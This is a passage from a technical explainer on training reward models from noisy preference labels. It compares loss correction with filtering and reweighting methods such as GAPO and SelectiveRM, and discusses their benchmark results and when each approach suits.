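In their table, the robust loss added 3.7 points at 40% flips and filtering added 1.7. At 20% flips, the gains were 1.4 and 0.6. These results don't support their claim that filtering is the most effective part. With 805 test prompts, gains of a point or less could easily be chance.

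A method can also reduce the weight of suspect pairs instead of removing them. *Learning Where It Matters* presents GAPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose margin would change a lot after a small change to the model. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on HH with GAPO ranked test pairs more accurately than models trained with methods designed for noisy labels, under both random and length-dependent flips. The paper describes GAPO's ranking of training pairs as an auxiliary signal, not an estimate of data quality.

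### Leaving suspect labels unmatched

SelectiveRM, the method from May 2026 in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, filters by comparing each label with the model's predictions for similar responses. Optimal transport is the mathematics of matching two collections at the lowest total cost. Here the collections are the recorded labels and the model's predictions. The cost of matching the label of response i with the prediction for response j is

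(distance between the two texts)² + (loss of prediction j on label i).

A match has a low penalty if the texts are similar and the prediction fits the label. Ordinary optimal transport matches every label, including the wrong ones, but SelectiveRM matches only a share κ and leaves out the labels with the highest penalties. It sets κ to one minus the error rate that cleanlab estimates, then trains the reward model on the matched labels and repeats the matching as the model changes.

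In tests on single responses with 20% flips, leaving labels out mattered more than comparing similar texts. The table shows mean squared error (lower is better).

| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Match all labels, ignoring text similarity | 0.079 | 0.118 | 0.078 |
| Match all labels, using text similarity | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
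| Leave some out, ignoring text similarity | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| Leave some out, using text similarity | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

The same tests included many older methods. The best of those that model the noise reached 0.070, 0.112 and 0.065 on the three datasets, and the best of the more heuristic ones, several of which select samples, reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Filtering had a slight edge overall, but Co-teaching, a well-known sample-selection method, did no better than forward correction on HelpSteer.

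These tests favor filtering because each response had one correct label and there was no sincere disagreement. With preference pairs, a sincere minority label would be hard to match, just as a wrong label is.

The paper also proves an upper bound on the model's true error, but only for the labels the method keeps. The bound gets smaller as κ falls, partly because it covers fewer labels. It doesn't show that the model will do well on the kinds of response the method leaves out.

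### When to correct and when to filter

Correction has the stronger theoretical case when flips are random, the developer knows their rate, and data is scarce. It keeps every label. In the earlier example with p = 0.6 and 10% flips, removing every label that disagrees with the majority would discard 360 sincere votes along with 60 flips.

Filtering suits clear pairs, because flips there are easiest to find and also do the most damage to what the labels reveal. With 10% flips, a label on a pair with p = 0.6 keeps about 63% of its information about the reward difference, while a label on a pair with p = 0.95 keeps only about 25%. Correcting the loss function can't recover the rest. If there are 1,000 labels on pairs with p = 0.95, removing those against the majority leaves 860, including about five flips, but also discards 45 sincere minority votes.

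Filtering also works better when flips follow a pattern that a constant rate doesn't capture, such as a tendency to favour long answers. The detector must not share that pattern, so outside reward models or fresh human judgements are safer than a model trained on the same labels. If the prompt is useless or both responses are bad, removal is the only one of the three treatments that helps.

A developer can also filter first and then correct the loss for the remaining flips, but must assume a lower flip rate in the correction. In the example with p = 0.95, filtering cuts the flip rate from 10% to about 0.6%.
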